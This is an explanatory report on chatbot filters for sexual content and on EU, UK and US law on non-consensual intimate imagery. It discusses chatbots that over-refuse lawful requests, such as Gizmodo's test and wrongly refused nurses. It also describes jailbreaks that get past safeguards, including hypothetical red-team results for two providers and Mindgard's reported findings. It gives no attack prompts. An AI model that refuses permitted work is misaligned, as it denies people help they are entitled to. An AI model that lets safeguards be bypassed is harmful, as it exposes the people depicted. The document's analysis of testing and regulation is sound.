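People who accept more false alarms are usually thinking of the worst material. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Wired that moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, "but not this one". Child-safety groups care most about misses for a similar reason. Common Sense Media faulted ChatGPT's age detection for missing apparent minors, not for being too strict with adults.

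The disagreement is partly about costs. Suppose a filter's score p is an accurate probability that an item is forbidden, a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F. Blocking does less expected harm than allowing the item when:

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the filter should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being forbidden. If a miss is only four times as harmful, the threshold should be 20%. A single threshold for all sexual material is therefore hard to justify. It should be low for an intimate picture of a real person and much higher for a love scene between invented adults.

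Health educators can argue that wrongly blocking questions about sex does serious harm. Ms. Magazine's *Don't Let AI Become the New Sex Educator for Adolescents* describes teenagers who turn to chatbots as schools cut sex education and reproductive health services become harder to reach. The writer warns against relying on chatbots for this, so she isn't arguing for looser filters. But a wrongful refusal does more harm to a teenager who has nobody else to ask.

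Speech advocates object that providers restrict lawful expression. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher quoted in an article by Tim Keary, says research has found that the rules and safeguards of popular models block some legal content and favour certain viewpoints. Gizmodo ran an early, informal test of five chatbots, and many of them refused to give information that a simple web search would find. Refusing such a request protects hardly anyone, so M is small and even a modest F should outweigh it.

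The advocates' argument is strong for education and fiction but weak for non-consensual intimate imagery, where a miss harms someone who never used the chatbot. Providers also have an incentive to set F too low. A miss can bring bad publicity, as it did for xAI, while a nurse who is wrongly refused usually leaves without complaining.

### Age checks and adult settings

A provider can avoid some of this conflict by giving adults a separate setting with looser rules. AI Dungeon has one safety setting for what the model writes and another for which stories by other players appear in searches. Both are restrictive by default, but players can change them, so someone can write explicit fiction without seeing anyone else's. Settings like these don't require proof of age, so a teenager can change them as easily as an adult.

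OpenAI's proposed adult mode would depend on age verification, which would require users to give up some privacy. Checking an identity document can link a person's legal name to an account containing sexual questions or stories. Estimating age from a face requires a photo, and predicting it from behaviour means analysing what the person writes. A separate company could do the check, tell the chatbot provider only that the user is over 18, and delete the document. That would reduce the data a leak could expose, but the user would have to trust the company to delete the document.

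Age checks also produce false alarms. If an automatic check misclassifies 2% of 50 million adults as minors, a million people must either prove their age or accept the stricter filter. The choice is hardest for people without identity documents and for those who would be in danger if a leak revealed their sexuality.

An adult setting also doesn't help a 16-year-old with a question about contraception, who needs a filter that can distinguish sex education from erotica. Adults can still be wrongly blocked too, because the provider must check for material that it forbids to everyone. AI Dungeon already allowed adult sexual content in 2021, and the false alarms came from its filter for material forbidden to all users.

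## What does the law require when safeguards can be bypassed?

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has required providers of image, video and audio generators to take reasonable measures against non-consensual intimate imagery, and to expect that some users will try to bypass them. The law doesn't require a filter that nobody can defeat. British and American law place more of the responsibility on people who make or share such material and on the platforms that host it.

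Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already banned a short list of practices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more. Point (ba) concerns intimate material of an identifiable person who hasn't consented, and point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material.

### What the EU ban covers

Point (ba) applies to realistic images, videos, audio "or similar material" that depict a person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. Consent must be explicit and must cover that particular generation or alteration, so posing for a nude photograph does not count as consent to an AI version. Only the depiction of the person has to be realistic, not the setting, so a believable nude of a politician standing on the Moon would count but a cartoon would not.

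The examples in the table apply the Regulation's wording and its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles.

| Output | Does point (ba) cover it? |
|---|---|
| Photorealistic nude of a colleague, made without her consent | Yes |
| The same colleague in a bikini | No, if her intimate parts stay covered |
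| Photorealistic nude of an invented adult | No, because it shows no identifiable person |
| An existing intimate photograph with a new background or more contrast | No |
| An existing intimate photograph altered to expose more | Yes, without consent to the change |
| Anatomical simulation for a patient who has explicitly agreed | No |

The ban therefore covers much less than most providers' own rules. A jailbreak that gets an erotic story about invented adults out of ChatGPT breaks OpenAI's rules but not point (ba). Even a written story about a real person probably falls outside the ban, unless courts read "similar material" broadly.

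The ban also leaves out much of what caused the outcry over Grok. If the ban had applied at the time, xAI could have argued that Grok's pictures of people in underwear or bikinis revealed no intimate parts. The Regulation leaves other laws on privacy or harassment in place, and those may still apply to such pictures.

### Three ways to break it

A provider breaks the law by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The clearest examples are "nudifiers", apps that turn a photograph into a fake nude. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes a service where the first few pictures are free and a user needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait. A regulator wouldn't have to examine such a service's filters, because its purpose alone makes it illegal. An app that makes intimate pictures of consenting adults can stay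 on the market only if it has a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown.

General chatbots face a different test. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official articles, gives two conditions, and a provider is in breach only if both hold:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.
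- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" that outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, prompt checks, content filters, usage limits, abuse detection and a way for people to report abuse. The list is optional, so a provider doesn't fail merely because it lacks one item. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material in the specific case. The assessment must include circumvention that the provider could reasonably foresee.

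The article's "reliably prevent" sounds close to a guarantee, whereas the recital's "sufficiently reduce" allows for some attempts to succeed. The recital's wording is more workable, since nobody knows how to build a filter for a free-form chatbot that stops every attempt. But a court could give more weight to the article's stricter wording.

The third way to break the law is to use a system for the purpose of making the material. This rule applies to deployers, which the AI Act defines as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A photographer who bypasses a chatbot's filter to digitally undress a client in a portrait would break this rule even if the chatbot's provider had done everything right. Someone who gets such a picture by accident would not, and neither would a business that uses a poorly protected generator only for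 lawful pictures.

The exception for personal use matters because many people who make these pictures do so privately. They can still face claims for damages and sometimes prosecution under national law, according to Berliner Zeitung's *KI-Nacktbilder sind seit 2. Dezember EU-weit verboten*. Germany's government wants to make the criminal law clearer. Wiedeking reports in *Wie die EU gegen KI-Nacktbilder vorgeht* that, about two months before the EU ban began to apply, the justice minister took the cabinet a bill that would make it a crime to produce or distribute sexualised deepfakes.

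A business can also hold more than one role. If the art centre offers its chatbot to the public under its own name, it may count as the chatbot's provider, even though it rents the model. It would then have to consider its own safeguards and couldn't rely only on those of the company that trained the model.

### Two providers and a new prompt

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, offer chatbots that edit uploaded photographs. Alder relies on refusal training and has no output filter. Before launch, it tests its chatbot with 1,000 plain requests to undress consenting volunteers in photographs, and the chatbot complies with 60. When Alder repeats those 60 requests, most succeed again.

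Alder would have trouble defending itself. Its own test made the outcome foreseeable, and the repeat showed that it was reproducible. Alder could argue that the recital doesn't require an output filter. That might be a good argument for a generator that can't draw nudity or a tool that never alters people, but Alder's generator can draw nudity and alter people. Its competitors check finished pictures, so a regulator could reasonably ask why Alder launched without such a check.

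Birch examines the photograph and the request together, checks every finished picture and suspends accounts after repeated blocks. It paid testers to adapt their attacks to its defences, and 2 of their 1,000 attempts succeeded. Birch fixed the faults behind both before launch. Four months later, a researcher reports a new kind of prompt that works in 30 of 100 attempts.

The outcome is now reproducible, and in a general sense it was foreseeable. Testers have found jailbreaks for a great many systems, so Birch must have known that somebody would eventually find one for its own. If that kind of knowledge is enough, nearly every capable image generator meets the first condition, and the case depends on whether the safeguards were adequate. Birch has a good answer on adequacy because it can show what it tested, how often the attempts succeeded and what it changed afterwards.

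The answer would be weaker if the new prompt only slightly reworded one that Birch already knew about. That kind of circumvention is much more specifically foreseeable, and an adaptive test should have found it.

The researcher's report also obliges Birch to take adequate corrective measures, so long as they are reasonable for its system. If Birch blocks only the exact wording and a small change brings the success rate back to 30%, it will struggle to claim that it has corrected anything. Mindgard made roughly this complaint about OpenAI's response to its findings. Neither the article nor the recital sets a deadline for the repair or a success rate below which a safeguard is adequate.

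There is a good case for not holding careful providers responsible for every jailbreak. If every successful jailbreak put the provider in breach, it could comply only by withdrawing photo editing or blocking many harmless requests, including those from artists and doctors. The person who deliberately defeated the filter is also more to blame than the provider. But the woman in the picture suffers the same harm whether the jailbreak was known or new, and only the provider can fix the system. Automatically excusing providers for new jailbreaks would be too generous, because an attacker can make almost any prompt new by changing a few words.

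The EU test is a sensible compromise, but it makes a provider's records very important. The word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs evidence that its safeguards work. A description of them was not enough for Canada's Privacy Commissioner in xAI's case. A provider would be in a much better position with independently checked records of how many bypasses were attempted, how many were blocked and how many succeeded.

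The European Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on 2 December and invited comments until 8 January 2027. According to Berliner Zeitung, it will remain unclear which safeguards count as adequate for an image generator until the guidelines settle the question. Such guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law, but the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation.

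### Models that people run themselves

Birch can repair its chatbot for every user at once, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. The European Union recognises this difference in recital 12, under which reasonable corrective measures depend partly on how the developer released the system, for example as open source.

Much will depend on the phrase "without significant technical modification", and the Regulation doesn't say which modifications count as significant. Retraining a model until it produces material it previously refused probably does. Turning off a separate safety checker may take very little skill, so a developer that relied only on such a checker would have a weaker defence than one that had also removed explicit pictures from the training data.

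### Who enforces the EU ban

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Under the AI Act's general rules on penalties, the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined up to €350,000.

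Which regulator is responsible depends on who built the product. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises chatbots whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This includes ChatGPT. The Commission also has powers over AI systems built into the largest online platforms, which include X. For these systems, it first looks at the risk assessments and audits that platforms must already carry out under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

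National authorities, such as Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, supervise most other systems. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

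Companies that never tried to comply are harder for the law to reach. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, but found hosted manipulated images of only eight. For 22, they found "gateway" pages that put the member's biography or portrait next to a link to an AI tool.

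The ban may not cover those gateway pages, because a page that links to a nudifier doesn't itself generate anything and so may not be an AI system. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover such pages and the misuse of open-weight models, and they want duties for the app stores, payment companies and hosts that nudifiers depend on. They also note that much of the harm occurs on small sites, often based outside the EU. Berliner Zeitung likewise calls action against foreign providers and locally installed models an unresolved question.

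On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether nudifiers were available or spreading through their services and what they had done about it. tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* explains that these requests could lead to an investigation and a fine, but don't establish that anyone broke the law.

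The doubts about enforcement are persuasive in the case of anonymous nudifiers but much weaker for well-known chatbots, whose providers have European customers and revenue to lose. The ban may therefore improve the filters on mainstream products before it has much effect on the services that cause the most deliberate harm.

### The UK and the United States

British and American rules mostly apply to people and platforms, so the quality of a chatbot's filter matters less to them.

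| Law | Main target | What it requires or forbids |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, points (ba) and (bb) | The tool, and professional users | No tools made for the material, reasonable safeguards on other tools, no use for that purpose |
| UK offence of creating intimate images | The user | No creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent |
| UK Online Safety Act | The platform | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and remove it |
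| US Take It Down Act | The person who publishes, and the platform | No publishing without consent; removal within 48 hours of a valid request |

The UK's offence of creating fake intimate images, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, came into force in February 2026. It applies to private users, whom the EU ban on use mostly doesn't cover. A person who makes a fake nude of an acquaintance can commit the offence regardless of whether the tool had a filter or how strong it was.

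Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, oversees online platforms and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026, after the public outcry over Grok's pictures. The investigation is examining whether X met its duties to assess risks and protect people in the UK from illegal content. In February, Ofcom said it couldn't investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images because of how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. The same picture could therefore raise different legal questions depending on whether a user made it in a reply on X or in Grok's own app.

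In the US, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including realistic fakes, of an identifiable person without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' material have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Shultz and colleagues report that newly enacted British rules set the same deadline, and criticise the EU for having no fixed deadline.

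It is easier to check whether a company met a 48-hour limit than whether its safeguards were "reasonable and adequate", but the limit starts only after somebody has found the picture. It also doesn't apply to a generator that keeps its pictures private. Grok's replies on X complicate the division between tools and platforms, because the chatbot both made the pictures and posted them. A court might have to decide whether the user, the company or both had published them.

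American state law may come closer to regulating the tool. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI in January 2026 and sent the company a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing non-consensual sexual images. That month, the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexualised pictures that Grok had made of her, arguing that Grok is a defectively designed product. If a court accepted that argument, it would have to ask whether xAI could reasonably have built in better safeguards, which is close to the question EU regulators now face.

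The European Commission opened its own proceedings against X over Grok on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act. It couldn't have used the new AI Act bans, which didn't apply until that December. Opening proceedings doesn't show that the company broke the law.

### Does the law protect safety testers?

A provider can't know whether its safeguards work unless somebody tries to defeat them, and a successful attempt produces material the law forbids. The European Union addresses this problem in recital 13, which mentions red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). But the recital covers only child sexual abuse material, and it protects testing only where national law provides a "without right" defence for people with a legitimate reason. A tester would need to check the law of each country involved before starting.

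No matching recital covers intimate imagery of adults. Testers can avoid most of the difficulty by using photographs of adult volunteers who have explicitly agreed to the pictures that might result, because material showing a consenting person falls outside point (ba). Testing with invented people is also lawful under that point, but it can't show how well a system protects real people. A test that uses a stranger's photograph has neither protection, even if its purpose is good.

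In the UK, too, the creation offence doesn't cover a test if the person depicted consents, and a reasonable excuse is a defence. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse material. The criminal ban in the US Take It Down Act applies to publication, so it doesn't cover a test on adult volunteers if the results stay private.

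A tester whom the law protects may still lack the provider's permission. OpenAI bans uninvited testing, even by a researcher who uses consenting volunteers and publishes nothing. Yet under the EU test, providers must correct misuse that others report. A provider that wants those reports early has a practical reason to say which tests it allows, what testers must do with the pictures and where to send the results.
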